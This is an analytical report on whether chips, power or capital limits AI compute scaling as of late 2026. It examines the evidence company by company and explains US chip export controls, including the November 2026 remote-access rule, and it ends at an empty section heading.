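# Which Input Limits AI Scaling, and What That Means for AI Governance

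## The inputs to AI scaling and what it means for one of them to bind

AI scaling is the practice of improving AI models by giving them more compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run them. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Compute comes from specialized chips, which need electric power, and the two together cost more than most developers can pay from their own earnings. A developer needs chips, power and capital at once, and a shortage of any one limits how much compute it can use, however much it has of the others.

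This dependence on physical goods draws policymakers to compute. Anyone can copy a file or an idea, but a data center full of chips is large, countable and hard to hide, and its parts come from a handful of firms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) bases much of its case for governing AI through compute on these properties. But restricting an input slows a developer only if the developer is already short of it or the restriction is severe enough to create a shortage.

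### Chips, power and capital

AI chips are processors that do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and sits beside the processor. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

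One such chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the servers, networking and cooling around it more than double that. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for them, and estimates that all the chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Utilities and grid operators supply the power, or the data center generates its own, usually from natural gas. The relevant input is electricity delivered to the site. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), an article in the magazine Works in Progress, argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them. A developer with land next to a power line still needs a large grid connection, the completed studies that go with it, permits and equipment.

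Capital comes from the AI companies' own revenue and shareholders, from cloud companies that buy chips and rent them out, and from banks, insurers and private-credit funds that lend against future rent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. For one recent buildout, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces $34.5 billion of debt for more than 1 GW of Google-designed chips that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will lease, and about $15.2 billion more for 1.43 GW of data centers to house them. Together, that is up to about $45 billion per gigawatt in debt alone.

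Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for training and running models, also increases capability by getting more out of the same chips, but developers can't buy it by the unit. Together with better hardware, it is rapidly making a model of any given ability cheaper to train and run, as Ostrovsky points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. *AI in 2030* treats algorithms and compute as closely linked, because the most useful new methods let developers use more compute and finding those methods seems to take compute too. The report calls this a key uncertainty, since capabilities could improve faster than it forecasts if compute is not the bottleneck. A limit on chips, power or capital therefore limits how much compute a developer has, and only indirectly limits how good its models become.

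### The smallest ceiling

To compare the three inputs, put them in the same unit. For each one, ask how many gigawatts of running data center it would support if the other two were plentiful. Then

usable compute = min(chips, power, capital)

The binding input is the one with the lowest of the three ceilings. Its shortage currently sets how much compute an actor can use, so a little more of that input would let the actor use more compute. Any amount of the other inputs that the actor holds but cannot use is slack.

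Suppose a company has 480,000 of the 1,000-watt chips. With the overhead factor of 2.5, they need 1.2 GW, but the company's sites can draw only 1.0 GW. It can raise $75 billion in total, counting what it has already spent, which at Huang's price would pay for 1.5 GW. Power binds, so the company runs 1.0 GW, leaving 80,000 chips idle and $25 billion of borrowing capacity it can't put to good use.

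If a government cuts the company's chips by 10 percent, the chip ceiling falls to 1.08 GW. That is still above the 1.0 GW power ceiling, so the company loses only spare chips, but a 10 percent cut in power takes it to 0.9 GW and removes 10 percent of its compute. If the cut in chips is 25 percent, the chip ceiling drops to 0.9 GW, chips become the binding input, and 0.1 GW of power goes unused. Chips start to bind once they are cut by more than one sixth (1 − 1.0/1.2), and capital once it is cut by more than one third (1 − 1.0/1.5). Smaller cuts don't affect the company's compute, but every chip or dollar withheld beyond those points reduces it.

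Adding more of the binding input increases compute only until another input binds. If the utility gives the company 10 percent more power, the company gains 10 percent more compute. But 50 percent more power adds only 20 percent more compute, because the company runs out of chips at 1.2 GW.

The same reasoning applies inside each input. An AI chip needs a processor die, HBM and advanced packaging (the step that joins the two, which TSMC mostly does under the name CoWoS), so chip output "scales only as fast as the slowest link", as Epoch AI puts it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor dies. An extra packaging line or memory plant that year would therefore have added considerably more AI chips than an extra die factory, which would have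 added few, if any.

Epoch AI also used this method in a 2024 report to forecast whether training runs could keep growing until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would permit, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The ceilings were 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ for power, 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ for chip manufacturing, 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² for training data, and 3×10³⁰ to 10³² for the unavoidable delays in passing signals through a very large training run. The report concluded that power would probably bind first and chips next, but the ranges overlap so heavily that this order is a best guess. It did not consider whether anyone would fund such a run. The data ceiling is very uncertain, but most of its range lies higher than those for power and chips, which helps explain why data appears less often in arguments about limits.

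The formula can mislead, mainly because inputs can partly replace one another. Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, so a company short of power can replace old chips with new ones and do more computation with the same power. A company that cannot get new chips can run more old ones if it has spare electricity. Developers can also pay more to get power sooner. Power from on-site gas often costs much more than grid power, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, but developers can afford it because chips are the larger expense. The 2024 report estimated that building and running new gas plants would add only about 20 percent to the cost of a cluster of Nvidia's H100 chips. The AI company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. The formula also describes a single moment, whereas developers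 add inputs over time. Epoch AI estimates that large chip clusters typically take one to two years to build and the largest data centers one to three, so the input that binds today may not be the one that limits what a company can run in 2028.

### Levers and their holders

A lever is a power that a government, company or other body can use to speed up, slow down or set conditions on AI development. A lever is strongest at a chokepoint, a stage of supply that so few actors control that one of them can hold up everybody else. ASML's position in lithography is the plainest case. The main levers are these:

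| Lever | What it acts on | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls (licence requirements for sending AI chips, HBM or chipmaking machines, or access to them, abroad) | Chips | The US government and several allied governments |
| Decisions on how much to produce and which customers to serve | Chips | TSMC, ASML, the HBM makers, Nvidia and other chip designers |
| Grid connections and the terms of supply | Power | Utilities and grid operators |
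| Land-use, construction and air-pollution permits | Power and sites | Local, state and national authorities |
| Permission and power for foreign companies' data centers | Power and sites | Governments of host countries |
| Loans, share purchases and guarantees | Capital | Banks, insurers, funds, shareholders, and suppliers that back their customers' debts |
| Compute allocation (how a company divides its compute among stronger models, safety work and customers) | The use of compute | AI companies, and legislatures that choose to regulate it |

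Many of these holders do not see themselves as governing AI. Communities that oppose a data center are often worried about electricity bills and water. Local opposition and government officials blocked $18 billion of data center projects in about a year, according to INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research. A lender that asks for a higher interest rate is pricing its own risk. These decisions can affect compute as much as a deliberate attempt to slow AI down, but no one designed that effect, and it may not last if the local grievance or the interest rate changes.

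The last row of the table is the only one that concerns how companies use the inputs rather than the inputs themselves. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the compute that companies use to make models more capable, by law or by voluntary commitment, and they try to define that work so that a company cannot evade the limit by relabeling it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of how the company allocates its own compute. A limit on this compute works whether chips or power are scarce, as long as it is below what the company would otherwise use. The drawback is that outsiders must know what happens inside the data center, which is much harder to observe than the building.

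### What decides whether a lever works

How much leverage an input gives its holder over a target usually depends on whether the input binds for the target, what share of the supply the holder controls, how easily the target can substitute something else, and how long a restriction would take to have an effect.

The words "for the target" matter in the first of these because two companies under the same rule can have different binding inputs. Suppose the company in the example has a rival with the same chips and capital but 2.0 GW of power. The rival runs 1.2 GW, and chips bind. The 10 percent cut in chips that had no effect on the first company reduces the rival's compute by a tenth. A claim that some input is "the" bottleneck should therefore specify whose bottleneck it is and when. Opinions differ even about American companies. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*,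 from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest constraint, while some cloud executives name capital.

A supplier can cut off at most the share of an input that it provides, so it can take away 25 percent of a company's chips only if it provides at least a quarter of them. TSMC does so for almost every designer of advanced chips. Most sellers of on-site gas generation provide a smaller share. SemiAnalysis counted 12 of them with more than 400 megawatts of US data center orders each, so if one refuses to sell, its customers can go to the others, although they may have to wait.

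A company can use substitutes to undo a cut that looks large enough to limit it. After losing 25 percent of its chips, the company in the example is 0.1 GW below what its power supply could carry. It lost 0.3 GW of chips but needs to replace only 0.1 GW to be back where it started. Data center developers facing long waits for a grid connection have turned to on-site gas, and Chinese firms under export controls have relied partly on smuggled chips and Huawei chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways control over chips could weaken: algorithmic progress that reduces the compute needed for dangerous AI, chips that no one has tracked, and countries that learn to make their own. Algorithmic progress is the hardest of the three to guard against because it needs no supplier whom a government could license or prosecute.

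Levers usually act on new supply and leave existing stocks alone, so their effects take time, which is the point people most easily overlook. TSMC makes the processor die about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and another quarter may pass between sale and use, so a halt in die production might take seven months to show up in running data centers. Chips already in place would keep working. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the company in the worked example grew at that pace, it began the year with 0.4 GW of chips and received 0.8 GW more. A year-long 25 percent cut in deliveries would have left it with 1.0 GW of chips instead of 1.2, which is exactly as much as its power connection can carry. The company would therefore have lost no compute that year, and would start to lose some only once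 its power supply had outgrown the chips it was still receiving.

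## Working out which input binds, for whom and for how long

The worked example started from three known ceilings. Real companies seldom publish theirs, so an outsider has to infer the binding input from other signs. Five steps usually get most of the way:

1. Name the actor, whether a lab, a cloud company or a country.
2. Look for idle stock, such as chips waiting for power or powered buildings waiting for chips. An input that lies idle is probably not the one that binds.
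3. See what the actor overpays for, or pays for earlier than it needs to.
4. Compare lead times (the time between ordering more of an input and being able to use it). The slowest input to expand tends to bind next.
5. Put a date on the answer.

### Name the actor

Treating the United States as a single actor would hide the difference between Google and Amazon. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said Google was installing large numbers of Nvidia chips because it could not get enough of its own chips, called TPUs, to fill its data centers. When Google asked TSMC for more, TSMC could offer only about 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. By the autumn, Amazon had racks of chips that it could not switch on. Faster grid connections would immediately help a company in Amazon's position but would hardly help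 one in Google's.

### Look for idle stock

The evidence on Amazon comes from internal documents that Business Insider obtained in October 2026. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes them in detail. Some data centers run by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had room for more racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips but not enough power to run them, so Amazon was keeping racks in warehouses. It expected to receive about $5 billion of racks in August and about $3 billion each month after that. Amazon replied that it routinely stores hardware near a site until the power is ready. Both accounts can be true, since chips and buildings arrive on separate schedules and some waiting is normal.

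The amounts are also modest. The documents cover deliveries, not how much equipment stood idle. At about $35 billion of chips per gigawatt, roughly the price in Anthropic's lease of Google-designed chips, the entire August delivery would come to about 0.15 GW. Amazon runs 13.9 GW of data centers, by the research firm Cleanview's count. So the racks are good evidence of what Amazon lacked at those sites, but weak evidence that the shortage was large.

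Companies sometimes hold idle stock because they expect a shortage, rather than because they are waiting for power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the four largest chip designers account for only about 62 percent of HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024. That fits reports that Chinese companies, expecting memory to become scarce, were stockpiling it ahead of US export controls.

Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip designer Broadcom, told analysts in September 2026 that the company could ship "significantly more" chips but wondered whether customers would deploy them on time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan blamed slow construction of data center shells and a shortage of memory, which Broadcom's customers buy elsewhere.

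Companies announce far more data centers than they build, so it is easy to overcount the buildings that have power. Developers planned to open about 16 GW of US data centers in 2026, but by April only about 5 GW was under construction, 龙 reports. The cloud company CoreWeave had contracts for 4.6 GW of power in November but only about 1.7 GW running (Sean, 2026, *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power*). Amazon has 44 GW in development, more than three times what it runs, and keeps an internal dashboard of power it has secured but might lose, for example by missing a construction deadline. Anyone who counts announced gigawatts as working ones will set the power ceiling too high and may wrongly conclude that chips are the binding input.

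### See what the actor overpays for

The rent for a running chip is the easiest price to find, but it covers the chip, the power and the building together, so it rises whichever of them is short. Renting one of Nvidia's B200 chips at short notice cost $6.01 an hour in mid-October 2026, about 40 percent more than in January. We can infer from this rise that compute is scarce, but to find out which input is short, we have to look at what buyers pay for each one.

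By Patel's numbers, the premium for on-site power matters little. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of owning and running an H100 from about $1.40 an hour to about $1.50, and some AI labs have signed contracts to rent H100s at $2.40 an hour. If a company can get power by paying an extra ten cents an hour for each H100, then power holds it back only for as long as it takes to get the equipment and permits and finish construction.

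Memory is different, because paying more mostly moves a limited supply from one buyer to another. Patel expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again. By July, higher prices for components, including memory, had added $20 billion to Amazon's planned spending for 2026, according to *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

TSMC and ASML barely use price to ration supply. They choose who gets it instead, so their prices understate the shortage. Patel says that TSMC has not been raising prices and that ASML has never raised them by more than its machines improved. Advance commitments are a better sign of the shortage. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, put the largest technology companies' commitments at nearly $2 trillion in August.

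Amazon has also started taking ownership of racks, and paying for them, before they reach the data center, apparently so that no competitor gets them first. It already has racks in storage because it lacks other inputs it needs to use them today, but it is paying early for more because it expects to be short of racks later. Other companies can't use the racks Amazon is storing, which can contribute to their shortages.

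There are also signs that capital is getting tighter. CoreWeave's interest bill is four times its operating income, and its customers are prepaying about $9 billion to fund construction. Amazon has been looking to sell about $8 billion of Nvidia chips to outside investors and rent them back. It pays for land, power, chips and buildings 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them, so rapid growth drains cash even when the investment is sound. Amazon nevertheless raised its planned spending for 2026 to about $220 billion, so capital was not yet what held it back.

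### Compare lead times

Epoch AI published estimates in 2025 of how long each kind of expansion takes. It sorted them by how much a lab has to invest in compute before it runs into that constraint:

| What the lab needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data center | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
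| A very large data center and its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory (a fab) | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's resulting rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to its lead times. OpenAI's compute was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would come around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The rule assumes that investors wait to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. If they don't wait, or if developers seek permits before they have the money, the delays overlap and the slowdown is smaller. Epoch AI says the true figure could be as low as four months per tenfold increase.

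The slowdown has not shown up yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of its estimates updated in November 2026, compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months.

Some of the lead times now look too long. Patel cites Amazon data centers that took as little as eight months. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan in October 2026 and plans volume production there in the first half of 2028. TSMC has also brought forward production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027. Building in Tainan, beside plants TSMC already runs, is presumably faster than starting from nothing, so four to five years is probably closer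 to the upper end of the range for a fab.

The table's order is more reliable than its numbers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says AWS usually orders servers only a few months ahead, according to 叶 in *远期需求旺盛！亚马逊AWS今明年产能都已被抢空，连2028年的算力都快没了*. Jassy was reassuring investors worried about overbuilding, and the early payments for racks suggest that buyers have to commit sooner than that. Still, a cloud company can usually get servers faster than a building, and a building faster than a fab.

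Patel expects ASML's lithography machines, which the fabs depend on, to be the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometers, 6,000 at 5 nanometers and 170,000 wafers of memory, which together need about 2 million passes through an extreme ultraviolet machine. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so each gigawatt of yearly output needs about three and a half machines. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and might make a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a worldwide total of about 700. That is enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if no one else used the machines. But Patel puts this year's additions in the United States at about 20 GW, so the ceiling matters only if demand keeps growing very fast.

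### Chips or power in late 2026

The case for chips begins with Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that four designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12 percent of its most advanced dies, which made packaging and memory the tighter limits. Epoch AI inferred each designer's chip sales from revenue and average prices, added the chips and parts in inventory, multiplied by what each type of chip contains, and divided by world supply. It counted supply from earlier months to allow for the weeks between making and packaging the dies and shipping the chips.

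The estimates have two main weaknesses. First, Epoch AI had to estimate unit sales and yields (the share of dies that work) because companies disclose neither, though its annual totals agree with several outside estimates. Second, a share of supply measures use rather than shortage, since what the four designers did not take could be spare capacity, purchases by other firms or an error in the model. The estimates also end with 2025 and treat 3-nanometer and 5-nanometer dies as one pool.

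AI chips are moving to 3 nanometers in 2026. Patel argues that the supply of dies is now a limit along with memory, because phone and PC makers have little capacity left to give up. SemiAnalysis's forecast, cited in the interview, is that Nvidia alone will take more than 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output by 2027.

TSMC's own statements support Patel. On October 15, 2026, it told investors that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked its customers' finances and power supply, and that 2027 would be tighter still (박 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). It had sent a team to look at power and data center construction in the United States. But its chairman, C.C. Wei, could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Chip shares had been falling, so TSMC had reason to sound confident. However, it would also lose money on fabs that nobody needs,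 so its check on power is better evidence than a customer's announced plans.

CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* takes the other side, calling power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress" and arguing that power, not silicon, now limits how quickly new compute can come online. It argues that chips no longer get cooler as their transistors shrink, while grid connections, transformers and permits are slow to arrive. The paper makes a good case that power is a serious limit, but it does not show that power is the tightest one, because it does not compare the number of chips available with the number the grid could run.

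Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had more direct evidence. In a podcast interview in late 2025, he described the company's biggest problem as "not a compute glut, but it's power", and spoke of chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Is Sitting on a Pile of Unused GPUs* (2025). He should know what Microsoft has in stock, but he was describing only one company, and the remark is now a year old.

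CSIS and Patel disagree less than it first appears. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and accepts that permits and interconnection queues push developers toward costlier on-site generation, but argues that the United States has many ways to make more power once companies are willing to pay. Many suppliers sell on-site gas generation, and batteries could free up about 20 percent of the grid, or 200 GW, by covering the few hours of peak demand, though Patel admits that the regulation would be hard. Chip factories offer no such alternatives. Patel is mostly looking at 2028 to 2030, while CSIS is concerned with how quickly a data center can connect now. Amazon's idle racks support CSIS's view of 2026 but are weak evidence about 2029.

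Research firms at SEMICON West, a chip industry conference in October 2026, declined to name a single main constraint. Besides chips, they listed power and the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding (Liu, 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*). That is probably a fair description of the industry as a whole, but it is of little use to someone choosing a rule, who needs to know which constraint holds back which company.

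The binding input also changes over time. Packaging was the usual complaint in 2023 and 2024, and power in 2025. Patel thought chips had replaced power as the main constraint by March 2026, but by October Amazon was waiting for power. Predictions of when a shortage will end can also be wrong. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AI infrastructure at AWS, promised Jassy in 2023 that the division's capacity shortage would end before 2027, but Amazon now expects demand to exceed its capacity throughout 2027.

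### The diagnosis in December 2026

| Actor | Binds now | Likely to bind next | Confidence in what binds now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Finished buildings with power | Chips, in 2027 or 2028 | Medium to high |
| Microsoft | Probably finished buildings with power | Chips | Low to medium |
| Google | Probably its own AI chips | Chips or power | Low |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Running compute they can rent | The same | High, but low on whether chips or power are behind it |
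| Chinese labs | Advanced chips | Chips, through 2027 at least | High |

Amazon is the only cloud company for which recent documents support the diagnosis and the company itself has partly confirmed it. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the September quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). A company that underspends while it has more customers than it can serve is probably held up by supply rather than money, although the timing of payments could also explain the gap. Google's row is the weakest because its evidence dates from March, before Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU compute between the second and third quarters. Google may since have caught up on chips and run short of sites.

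OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their providers' shortages affect them too. Financing has also limited them. Patel says suppliers refused to sign with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, and returned once it had raised the money. Anthropic signed for less than it could have, to avoid bankruptcy if its revenue fell short, and then had to seek capacity at short notice from providers it would earlier have avoided. In the spring, Patel estimated that each lab had 2 to 2.5 GW and expected both to have at least 5 GW by the end of the year.

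Little cloud capacity is left to rent. AWS has sold all of its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and a good part of it for 2028, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* (2026). Cloud companies also need chips for their own products. Microsoft gives chips to its Copilot assistant before its cloud customers, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*. A lab can therefore be short of compute even when its provider has chips and power.

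Most of the evidence suggests that chips are the limit for Chinese labs. They cannot freely buy the best foreign chips, domestic factories have not made up the difference, and Chinese firms have hoarded memory and bought smuggled processors. CSIS expects China to make up for weaker chips by running more of them in larger clusters, which takes more electricity for the same work and so only makes sense for labs with electricity to spare. A particular Chinese data center could still be waiting for a grid connection, but chips will probably remain the limit for the labs as a group through the end of 2027, unless Washington loosens its export controls or Chinese factories expand much faster than they have so far.

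## Chips as a lever: export controls and the concentrated supply chain

Chinese labs are short of chips largely because the United States and its allies have kept chips from them. The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Chips are easier to restrict than electricity or funding because only a handful of firms make the advanced ones, and they are countable goods that cross borders, where customs officers already make checks. A government has little control over another country's electricity, and a company refused by one bank can try another. The United States had also licensed exports of weapons and sensitive machinery for decades, so it could add AI chips to an existing list without a new law from Congress.

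### Who can stop what

| Stage | Who controls it | What they can hold up | Delay before running compute is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | New leading-edge fabs anywhere | Years |
| Processor dies | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | Any designer without its own fab | About seven months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly every designer of AI chips | Half a year, or longer if the target has a stockpile |
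| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished AI chips | Several months |
| Chip design and sales | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Sales to a particular customer | About a quarter |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro and others | Deliveries to a particular customer | Weeks to months |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | A particular customer's access | Days |

These companies make money by selling, so they seldom use their position to restrict who can buy. Nvidia's Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump to allow some direct sales to China and to keep the controls loose, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. In practice, it is governments that use the chokepoints, by deciding whom the companies may sell to. The Dutch government, for example, has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

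The delays in the table are rough, but their order matters. A control near the top takes years to reduce anyone's compute, but it is very hard to evade because the machines are the size of a bus and need ASML's engineers to keep them running. A control near the bottom works almost at once, but it has to stop thousands of small, valuable objects from changing hands.

Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, shows why it matters which stage of the supply chain export controls target. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make millions of AI dies a month. SMIC's advanced capacity was heading for 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so Huawei had dies to spare. Its output was limited by high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as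 much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, and that with Chinese-made HBM alone it could stay around 1 percent through 2028. The United States added HBM to its export controls in December 2024, and that measure probably now limits Huawei more than any restriction on its dies.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American export controls. A cloud company in Thailand that wants to buy 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, in servers assembled in Taiwan, may need an American licence even though the goods never enter the United States.

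Whether a chip needs an export licence depends first on how powerful it is. The controls measure this by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The B200's is about 36,000. Both are far above the main threshold of 4,800. Some less powerful chips also need a licence if they have high performance for their area, because otherwise a buyer could get the same compute from a larger number of small chips.

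A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just below it. After the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original rules, Nvidia created the H20 for the Chinese market. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began requiring a licence for them too, in April 2025.

American law usually covers a server made in Taiwan because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a product made abroad is subject to US controls if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, and practically every advanced fab does. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a December 2024 rule extended this reach to more foreign-made goods, alongside new controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment.

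The Bureau then looks at the destination, the buyer and the use. Exporting any advanced AI chip to certain countries requires a licence. These include China, which is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The end-user test also covers buyers outside those countries if their parent company is based in one. Selling to a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore requires a licence, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May. The end-use test applies to sellers who have "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which in export law includes ignoring obvious warning signs.

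The effect of a licence requirement depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications. It can presume refusal or decide case by case, so a change of review policy can matter as much as a change to the list of controlled items. In January, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of chips like Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, provided that the chips' total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter also has to certify that American buyers have enough supply and that the sale won't delay their orders, which will be hardest to do when chips are scarce in the United States.

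Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November.

### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, the Thai company could have bought its 1,000 chips and rented all of them to Alibaba. The Bureau had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing over a network did not count as an export (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026), so a Chinese company could use chips that it was not allowed to buy.

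The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of that gap. It took effect as an interim final rule on November 19, 2026, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau will review licence applications case by case.

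"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, which would draw less than 1.5 megawatts, including cooling and networking. The Thai company's 1,000 B200s are three times the limit. In a year, 750 H100s running at a realistic 40 percent of their peak speed could do about 10²⁵ operations, not far short of the usual estimates for training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. So the threshold rules out training a frontier model at a rented site, but still permits some serious work.

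Several details affect how easily companies can get around the limit:

- Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Unconnected sites apparently count separately, so a Chinese company might rent several small ones. That would be little use for training one large model, which needs its chips to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for serving customers.
- The control also applies after the sale. If a data center later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase.
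- Controlled chips inside a foreign-made product still count, however small their share of its value. Other export rules often exempt products with little American content.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or a social media user sees next, are exempt. The chips that run them can also train language models, so the Bureau will have to judge what a customer is really doing.

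Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for companies that hope to expand but fairly mild for those that already have all the chips they want. Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule's claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal are contestable, and could expose operators who thought they had followed the law.

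The rule also requires a licence for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The Thai company would now need a licence even if it never served a Chinese customer. Companies with an American parent are exempt as long as the seller reports the sale. The rule restores older licence requirements for many other countries, including the Gulf states, which have been negotiating with Washington over chips.

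The remaining major change affects chip factories (fabs), which see a customer's design but can't easily tell where the finished chip will end up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires fabs and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do this by showing, for example, that the packaged chip has no HBM and few enough transistors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives the limit as 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer, or its parent company, is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer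 to have chips made at TSMC through an office elsewhere.

How well these controls work will depend on the Commerce Department, which will enforce them and decide the licence applications but may not have wanted the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

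Even so, the early effects seem large. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put related loans on hold.

### How controls leak

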